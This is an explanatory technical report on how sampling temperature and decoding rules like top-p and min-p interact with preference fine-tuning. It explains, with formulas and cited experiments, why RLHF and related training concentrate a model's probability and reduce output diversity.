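# How preference fine-tuning changes the role of sampling temperature and decoding choices

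## How models sample text and what preference training does

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To write, a program draws one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random this draw is. Related decoding settings, such as top-p, limit which pieces can be drawn. Preference fine-tuning is a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward the answers people prefer, and nearly every chat assistant has gone through it. This tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer outputs, so a given temperature or top-p may have a smaller or different effect than it did before.

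In this report, a base model is one trained only to predict text, and a tuned model has also gone through instruction and preference training.

### From scores to a token

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 32,000 in Meta's early LLaMA models. At each step the network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences at each step compound. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the model produces the answer made entirely of most likely tokens about once in 38,000 samples. If that probability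 is 0.99, it produces that answer more than a third of the time.

Temperature, written T, divides the logits before the softmax. With z_i for the logit of token i, the probability becomes

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Dividing the logits z_i by T is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, because exp(z_i / T) is exp(z_i) to the power 1/T and the common divisor cancels. A token twice as likely as another at T = 1 is four times as likely at T = 0.5, and only about 1.4 times as likely at T = 2. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it, but the ranking of tokens is the same at every positive temperature. The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution has the same form and describes how a system stays near its lowest-energy state when cold and spreads over more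 states as it heats up.

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that many programs treat this setting as greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This software convention agrees with the formula's limit as T approaches zero.

### Rules that shorten the list

Always taking likely tokens works badly on open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a base model from OpenAI, continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts in parallel to find a highly probable whole, produced repetitive loops. Part of the reason is a feedback effect they measured, in which the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Sampling from the full distribution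 instead produced incoherent text. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together receive too much probability.

Several rules cut off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from them. No fixed k suits every step. After a generic opening, hundreds of nouns may be reasonable, and a small k discards most of them. In the middle of a set phrase, only one token may be reasonable, and a large k lets in unsuitable ones. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling to fix this. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, so the set grows where the distribution is flat and shrinks where it is peaked. In GPT-2, the set typically held between one and a thousand tokens. The researchers judged each method by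 whether its text was about as probable, under the model, as human text. Beam search produced text that was more probable than human text, sampling from the full distribution produced text that was less probable, and top-p came closest.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) defines min-p, a newer sampling rule that multiplies a base value, often 0.05 to 0.1, by the probability of the most likely token and drops every token whose probability falls below the result. At a base value of 0.1, a token is kept only if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token.

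In an example from Raschka, five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. If temperature acts first, the three rules keep different numbers of tokens as T changes.

| T | Probabilities after temperature | Kept by top-k, k = 3 | Kept by top-p, p = 0.8 | Kept by min-p, base 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014, 0.003 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
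| 2 | 0.348, 0.246, 0.191, 0.130, 0.085 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature because temperature doesn't change their ranking. The tokens that top-p and min-p keep do depend on temperature, and much more strongly with a real vocabulary than with five tokens. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". The probability of "light" is 98.3 percent at T = 1 and 34.4 percent at T = 3. The tokens outside the top six together rise from roughly 0.1 percent to about 46 percent, because there are so many of them. At T = 3, top-p at 0.9 keeps most of these tokens, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

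The order of the steps therefore matters, and it differs between programs. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, applies any penalties for repeated words, then temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws the token. Programs usually apply temperature before the cuts, as vLLM does. The exception is llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Debian's manual page for its *llama-server* component gives a default order of top-k, top-p, min-p and then temperature. The cuts there act on the model's own probabilities, so a high temperature can redistribute probability among the remaining tokens but cannot bring back a discarded one. Two people who both report "T = 1.5, top-p 0.95" may be sampling from quite different distributions.

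Users of commercial models often can no longer set the temperature, top-k or top-p. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores custom values for all three, and Google now tells developers to remove these deprecated parameters from their requests. For Gemini 3 models in general, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard reasoning tasks. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many vendors' models, lists the same three parameters as unsupported in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If a user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* is right, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off. When a vendor hides these settings,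 it chooses how tokens are picked, while users of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, can still choose for themselves.

### What each training stage rewards

Entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence help in comparing distributions. Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The KL divergence of P from Q, Σ p log₂(p/q), is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when the outcomes come from P. Mistaking a fair coin for the nine-in-ten coin gives a divergence of about 0.74 bits per toss. Swapping P and Q can change the value, and the reverse mistake gives only 0.53 bits. Mistaking a fair coin for a two-headed one gives an infinite divergence, because Q assigns tails a probability of zero.

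Pretraining, the first and largest stage, produces the base model. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this stage minimises the KL divergence of the training text's distribution from the model's distribution. In practice, the loss at each position in a huge body of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the loss is averaged over text that people wrote, it is high when the model gives almost no probability to something people do write. If writers continue a sentence in fifty ways, the model gets the lowest loss by spreading probability over all fifty, in proportion to how often each occurs.

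A base model continues text, so it may not answer a request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers, often written by people. SFT usually uses the same loss as pretraining, so it still trains the model to match a distribution, but a much narrower one made up of assistant-style answers, often with only one per prompt.

Preference fine-tuning starts from comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score r. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), so an answer that scores one point higher is preferred about 73 percent of the time. Then the language model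 generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually limits how far the language model can drift from its starting point. The procedure assumes, as Chaudhari and colleagues make explicit, that a single numerical score can express what the user wants and that a network can learn that score from the comparisons available.

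Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like reinforcement learning with a reward model, it favours a wider margin for the answer that people preferred.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), commonly after the other stages or mixed in with them. An automatic check supplies the score, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Like RLHF, RLVR trains the model to score highly, but it uses no human preferences and may affect the variety of outputs differently than RLHF or DPO does.

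Suppose that a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and that in human text A follows it 60 percent of the time. The model gives A the probability q and B the rest. The pretraining loss is lowest when q matches the human frequency of 0.6, where it averages 0.97 bits; a model that put 99 percent on A would have a loss of 2.67 bits. Now let a reward model score A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The average reward is 0.9 + 0.1q, which depends only on the scores and not on how often people write each answer. It is therefore highest at q = 1, where the model never gives B, although B is nearly as good and 40 percent of writers would have chosen it. In practice, the penalty for drifting keeps q below 1, by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty.

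The decoding settings in use today predate most work on preference tuning. Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p for a base model, where tens or hundreds of tokens may be plausible at a single step and the risk is sampling one of the thousands of implausible ones. People now mostly apply it to tuned models, where one token holds nearly all the probability at many steps. By default, llama.cpp applies top-p at 0.95 before temperature. If the most likely token has more than 95 percent of the probability, top-p removes every other candidate, so T = 0.1 and T = 2 give the same token.

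*The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, reports the results of asking a model for one unconventional cat name three times at each of three temperatures. All six names at T = 0.2 and T = 0.7 began with "Sir Whiskerflame". At T = 1.4 the answers were "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews". The page attributes Sir Whiskerflame's dominance to the training data, which may be right, but nine samples prove little. Without giving the base model the same prompt, nobody can tell whether pretraining or tuning made that name so likely. The general question is how temperature, a setting designed for distributions with many plausible continuations, affects a distribution with few.

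## Why preference training concentrates probability

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting is usually the KL divergence of the trained distribution π from the starting model π0, commonly the product of SFT, multiplied by a number β that the developers choose. For one prompt, training maximises the average reward minus this penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π0(y)),

where both sums run over every possible answer y. The distribution that maximises J has a short formula, and that formula explains much of the concentration.

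### The optimum of reward minus penalty

Merging the two sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The values π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing them by their sum, Z, produces a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective becomes J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

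This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with β as the temperature and reward in place of negative energy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that control theorists, reinforcement-learning researchers and language-model researchers each arrived at it independently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π0 as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. DPO has the same target, and its derivation solves the formula for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model (*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, 2026). Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-rated of several answers, also shifts a distribution toward reward.

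Z cancels when comparing two answers A and B:

ln(π*(A) / π*(B)) = ln(π0(A) / π0(B)) + (r_A − r_B) / β.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely under π0 and that raters prefer A 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the preference odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. With β = 0.1, the odds of A at the optimum are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7, so the tuned model gives A 98.3 percent of the time. The table shows the share of A at the optimum for other preferences and values of β.

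| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. It describes the result as a bias toward majorities, meaning that where groups of raters disagree, the model almost always gives the larger group's answer. An earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), named the extreme case "preference collapse".

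Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to trivial choices. They argue that even if a rater is nearly indifferent between two synonyms, the optimum would use one of them nearly all the time. The table shows that this depends on β. A 51–49 preference is enough to produce this effect at β = 0.01 but changes little at β = 0.1, and exact indifference leaves the starting odds unchanged.

Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, and say much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 60 percent of raters pick the correct answer and the rest make a mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98 percent of the time has in effect taken a majority vote.

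Reward and β affect the results in the table only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and values of β from projects with different reward scales aren't comparable. The results also depend on the starting odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, while a better but rarer answer has 1.0 and −5.95. The optimum favours the more common answer when β is above about 0.13 and the better one when β is below that.

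Applying a temperature of 10 to whole answers would turn 98.3 percent back into 60, because it takes the tenth root of the odds. But it wouldn't restore the starting model, because it would also take the tenth root of the odds in π0. If one of two equally good answers used to be a thousand times more likely than the other, it would end up only twice as likely.

Ordinary software can't do even this, because it applies temperature to one token at a time. Suppose the top token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has 99.99 percent of the probability and the other 31,999 share the rest evenly. At T = 10, the top token comes up about once in 4,500 draws, and the text is noise. Much smaller increases also damage the text. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At T = 1.4, the doctors' names and families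 varied more, but many of the stories contained non-words, and one broke down into fragments of code.

### When tuning equals a lower temperature

Preference training isn't generally equivalent to lowering the temperature, because it can change how answers rank by probability. An answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand samples can become the most common one if its reward is high enough. Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of tokens, and it also preserves the ranking of whole answers if it is applied to their probabilities directly rather than token by token.

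It is the same in one special case. Suppose that the reward is a constant plus α ln π0(y), so that it rises with how likely the starting model already finds the answer. Inserting this into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β),

which is π0 at a whole-answer temperature of β/(α + β). Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the case α = 1, where the model's own log-probability is the entire reward. With β = 0.1, the optimum is the starting distribution raised to the eleventh power, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.09.

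Human preferences might contain a weaker version of this reward. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it truer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters therefore favour typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times its log-probability under a base model. The optimal policy is then proportional to π0^(1 + α/β) multiplied by exp(r_true/β). Among answers of equal true quality, the second factor is constant, so their relative probabilities depend only on the sharpened π0. Typicality therefore breaks ties, which are common in tasks such as telling a joke.

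To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

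This is good evidence that α is positive, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which is a drastic sharpening. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent among answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). For a 200-token answer, that is only 1.03, which is hardly any sharpening, although at β = 0.01 it would be about 1.3. The fit also used helpfulness ratings, which may not be on the same scale as a reward model's scores. Finally, equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more probable answer may be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to prefer it.

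If people's bias toward conventional text is real, better measurement won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that estimates people's preferences perfectly can reproduce this bias, and that collecting more preferences doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a way of prompting the tuned model to recover some of the lost variety.

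### Temperature on tokens and on whole answers

The exponents in these formulas apply to whole answers, while the temperature setting in a program applies to single tokens. The two can have very different effects. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model asked for 2 + 2 begins by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. Suppose a guess can continue in ten equally likely ways, so each complete guess has probability 0.06, while a plan can continue in only one way, so the complete plan has probability 0.4.

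A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power. Applying it to each token gives weights of 0.6⁴ for guessing and 0.4⁴ for planning at the first step, so the model guesses 83.5 percent of the time. Applying it to whole answers gives each of the ten guesses a weight of 0.06⁴ and the single plan a weight of 0.4⁴, so the model plans 99.5 percent of the time. Greedy decoding goes wrong in the same way as token-level temperature, beginning with a guess even though the plan is by far the most likely complete answer.

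Raising the temperature to T = 2 lowers the share of guesses from 60 to 55 percent if temperature acts on tokens, but raises it to 79 percent if temperature acts on whole answers.

The difference comes from rescaling. Token-level sampling makes the probabilities sum to 1 at every step, so it ignores how many continuations follow each token and how likely they are. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of these per-step corrections is the same for every possible text, which is practically never true. Tomihari and Sato calculate the exact gap. For a power k, which is 1/T, the whole-answer odds between tokens a and b equal the token-level odds multiplied by

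exp((1 − k)(H_k(a) − H_k(b))),

where H_k(a) is the Rényi entropy of order k, a measure of how spread out the continuations after a are. In the example, the entropy is ln 10 after a guess and zero after a plan. With k = 4, the odds of planning over guessing are therefore 10³, or a thousand, times higher with whole-answer temperature.

When preference training sharpens a model's distribution over whole answers, the result differs from sampling the starting model at a low temperature, even if all the answers are equally good. Training favours opening words that lead to a few very likely answers over those that lead to many less likely ones. Raising the token temperature afterwards can't reverse this, because the correction needed for each token depends on everything that might follow it.

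### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the formula for π*. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and treats the penalty as only counteracting that term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, on the grounds that π* gives a positive probability to every answer π0 can produce.

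The proof is correct, but its definition of collapse is too narrow to be very useful. At β = 0.1, the answer that 20 percent of raters prefer has a positive probability, but it is only about one in a million, so hardly any user will see that answer. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising reward without a penalty leads to a degenerate distribution. The pressure towards collapse therefore comes from the reward, and a larger β weakens that pressure.

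A narrower version of the argument against the penalty is sound. The term −β KL(π ‖ π0) equals β times the entropy of π, which favours variety, plus β times the average of ln π0, which favours answers that were likely under the starting model. Because β scales both parts, raising it to get more variety also pulls the model back toward its untuned behaviour. Slocum and colleagues propose a training objective that weights each part separately.

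The formula also limits how much collapse the objective can explain. If answers A and B have the same reward, the term (r_A − r_B)/β is zero and they keep their starting odds at any β. If A was fifteen times as likely as B before training, it is still fifteen times as likely at the optimum.

Exact ties are normal in RLVR because every correct answer typically scores 1. A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare and training treats even a scoring error as a preference. At β = 0.01, a scoring error of 0.05 changes the odds between two equally good answers by a factor of about 148.

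GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the optimum can have several peaks but argue that common settings give it only one. They say this happens when rewards vary and β is small. With β = 0.001, which they call a common choice, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely under the starting model. They say it also happens when rewards are equal but the starting model gives one of the good answers much more probability than the others, because the optimum keeps that imbalance.

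GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about varied rewards is strong and applies directly to RLHF. Their argument about equal rewards shows only that the objective keeps the starting model's variety among good answers without adding to it. This falls short of their definition of multimodal, which requires all high-reward answers to have a high probability and so asks for more variety among good answers than the starting model had. Overall entropy may still fall, since the bad answers disappear.

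Their experiment with equal rewards produced more collapse than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. This is an RLVR task, and at the optimum the two numbers would keep their starting odds. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which was the more likely output before training. The optimum can't explain the runs that ended in 2, so some of the collapse must come from the training process.

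### What real training does

Most of the work on this process concerns RLVR, where tied rewards make the effect easy to isolate. Some recent RLVR methods drop the KL penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the objective then does not depend on how the model divides its probability among correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that gives fifty different correct ones, so chance and the details of the algorithm determine the final distribution.

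Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as the penalty β approaches zero, the optimal distribution approaches that of the starting model with wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Although a model can easily learn to reproduce one correct answer token by token, it must coordinate every token choice to spread probability over all correct answers in the right proportions.

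Dymetman demonstrates the problem with strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A string is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 strings valid. The model chooses each token from the previous one alone, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of them. The exponential of the entropy, which measures the effective number of strings, is about seven for the filtered starting model but barely above one for the trained model at the smallest values of β. Other settings of the same model come much closer to the filtered distribution, but training doesn't reach them because the objective favours validity so strongly.

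Language models are far more capable than this toy, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. However, even a version of the toy that could represent the filtered distribution exactly collapsed when β was small, because the steep early gain from validity drew it toward a single string. Training it first with a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably, so the result depends on the course of training as well as its target. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports a similar effect in simple simulations, where minimising KL(π ‖ π*) can move probability onto only some of the wanted categories within a few steps, even when the model could represent them all.

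Collapse isn't inevitable. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) describes a toy problem with a hundred possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, kept some probability on both groups at every positive β tested.

One likely reason training favours some correct answers over others is that a model learns only from the answers it samples. If it samples eight answers per prompt, an answer with a 30 percent probability appears at least once in 94 percent of batches, while one with a 0.1 percent probability appears in fewer than 1 percent. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves for RLVR that correct answers that were already likely have a higher chance of being reinforced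 and also receive disproportionately larger boosts. Among wrong answers, the most likely ones receive the strongest penalties.

Training on one context also changes a model's outputs in others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that the internal representations of different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Because of this overlap, one component of each update has its largest effect on the token that the model just sampled, even in unrelated contexts. When the reward is positive, that component makes the model more likely to write what it already tended to write. Consistent with this, entropy fell during reinforcement learning in Tomihari's experiments.

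DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, but it has a related problem. Its loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, and doesn't specify where the rest of the probability goes. In tests with the small Pythia-410M model on Anthropic's preference data, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the probabilities of both answers could fall while the margin grew. The lost probability went to outputs the model was already confident about. Also, a 60–40 split exists only if several people judge the same pair. When a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so only the end of training or the influence of other examples stops the margin from growing.

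Stopping training early can leave a model less concentrated than the formula predicts, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train these models to convergence. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log odds between two outcomes change linearly with the number of steps under idealised training. In the simplest version, without a penalty, each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(0.01 r), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and have the 60–40 reward gap of 0.405, they would reach a 60–40 split after 100 steps, and the higher-reward answer would have 98.3 percent of the probability after 1,000. Training longer has the same effect here as lowering β, so the reported β alone doesn't determine how concentrated the finished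 model is.

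## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

RLHF's reputation for making models repetitive began with a widely read 2022 forum post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was tuned to follow instructions but not trained with RLHF. When asked whether bugs are real, the model replied nearly every time, even at T = 1, that there is no one answer to this question, and many of the tokens had a probability above 99 percent. If someone changed a few words midway, the reply often returned to the same closing sentence. The author called this "mode collapse" and blamed RLHF, but later added a correction after learning that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on sample answers that people had rated highly.

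A follow-up post in 2023 tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The earlier model strongly preferred 97 when asked for a random number up to 100, and the RLHF model did not. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. This evidence is thin because it covers few prompts and only the entropy of a single number. A commenter also objected that token entropy can miss the repetition that readers notice. OpenAI researchers had once over-optimized a model for positive text, and its stories turned into wedding parties whatever the prompt. The wording of such stories can vary at every step even if they all end the same way.

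It is also not entirely clear whether SFT or RLHF causes the loss of variety. Human preferences shaped text-davinci-002 without any reinforcement learning, because it was trained to imitate answers that people had chosen as good. Separating the effects of the two stages requires checkpoints that descend from the same base model, and measures that compare whole answers as well as single tokens.

### One prompt and many prompts

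Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran such a comparison on Meta's LLaMA 7B. They first trained it by SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Next they trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They used the reward model for RLHF, with a β of 0.05, and separately for best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

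The measurements of variety use 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, sampled at T = 1. Per-input diversity compares the summaries of a single post, then averages over all posts. Across-input diversity takes one summary from each post and compares those. A model can score low on the first measure and high on the second if it writes nearly the same summary of a given post every time but a different one for each post.

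Both measures need a score for how much the texts in a set differ. Kirk and colleagues scored differences in wording by counting the distinct sequences of one to five tokens, with a correction for length. They scored differences in meaning with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns each text into a vector. They subtracted the average cosine similarity of the vectors from 1, so identical texts score 0. For a third score, they used another network to judge whether sentences from different texts imply or contradict each other.

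RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, while the difference across posts was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of models from Meta, and obtained these scores for the largest one, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| OPT 6.7B | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
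| Wording, across posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, across posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In LLaMA, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and didn't have this effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it. Kirk and colleagues treat the drop as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls a model toward one style whatever the input. The effect looks weak in the OPT results, where the smallest model had a clear gap in variety of meaning (0.63 against 0.73) and the largest had none. The loss of variety for a single prompt is the robust finding, since it was large at all five OPT sizes.

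It is harder to explain why the summaries became less varied, and generally worse, when Kirk and colleagues raised β, the strength of the penalty. According to the formula for the optimum, a larger β keeps the model closer to the SFT model, which was more varied here, so it should have made the summaries more varied. This mismatch, though it comes from one experiment, is further reason to doubt that trained models sit at the optimum.

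The other puzzle is that they found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models trained to follow instructions. They suspect the cause is their measures, which suit short texts better than the long answers these models give. Another possible reason is the training data. The SFT model for summaries learned from thousands of human writers, but the one for instructions learned from the outputs of a single model, text-davinci-003, so it may have had little variety left for RLHF to remove. We can't test this explanation with their comparison because it doesn't measure how much variety the base model had.

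### The branching factor

Comparing tuned models with their base models calls for a measure that works on any kind of text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens the model is choosing between at an average step. For a prompt x and answers Y of N tokens, it is

B = exp(H(Y | x) / N),

where H is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers, in natural-log units. Dividing by N gives the average entropy per token, and the exponential turns this into a number of equally likely options. A model that faced a fair coin flip at every step would have a branching factor of 2. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it would be about 1.38, and a model with no choice at all would have a branching factor of 1.

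Nobody can list every possible answer, so the researchers estimate B from samples. They draw 50 answers to each prompt at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. For short answers, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, average it over the answer and then over the samples, and take the exponential. For long answers, they replace the entropy with the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model drew, which needs one probability per step instead of thousands. They prove that the two averages converge as an answer gets longer, and in tests with Llama 3 the gap became small within about 20 tokens. Finally, they average the estimates over all prompts in a task.

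The top-p setting affects the result because the entropy covers only the tokens it keeps. A step where one token has 90 percent of the probability can therefore count as no choice, and the nine-in-ten coin would score 1 instead of 1.38. A finite sample also misses rare continuations, so Yang and colleagues advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds. Values for models with different vocabularies aren't comparable, because a vocabulary of longer tokens divides the same text into fewer choices. Ratios between a base model and its own tuned version avoid this vocabulary problem.

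Base models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families usually had two to five times the branching factor of their tuned versions, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing, stories and continuing random strings. The gap was largest at the start of an answer, where some base models had a branching factor of about 12 and their tuned versions about 1.2. If those values held for 20 tokens, the base model would have about 4 × 10²¹ effective openings and the tuned model about 38. Tuning affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

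The size of the gap depends heavily on the conditions. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues sampled at T = 0.6 on science and mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt. The branching factor was nearly the same for the base version of Llama 3 70B (1.31) and the tuned one (1.28).

The branching factor also tends to fall over the course of an answer, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, with or without tuning. So the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own growing text. Tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper. Unexpected news also raises the branching factor. When the researchers gave a model a plan and then told it that part of the plan had failed, its next step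 had a higher branching factor than when they told it that all was well. The increase was smaller in heavily tuned models.

This decline can lower a model's average simply because its answers are longer, so Yang and colleagues compared models at equal lengths. On exam questions, Llama models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had lower branching factors than the ordinary tuned versions at every length, including the first few tokens. This suggests that imitating one other model can narrow the distribution at least as much as ordinary tuning does.

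To test how tuning narrows a model, Yang and colleagues ran another experiment in which the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote answers. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller tuned Llama 3 8B supplied one word. Most interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. The drop was slower on exam questions. They conclude that tuning mainly steers a model toward openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already had a narrow range of continuations.

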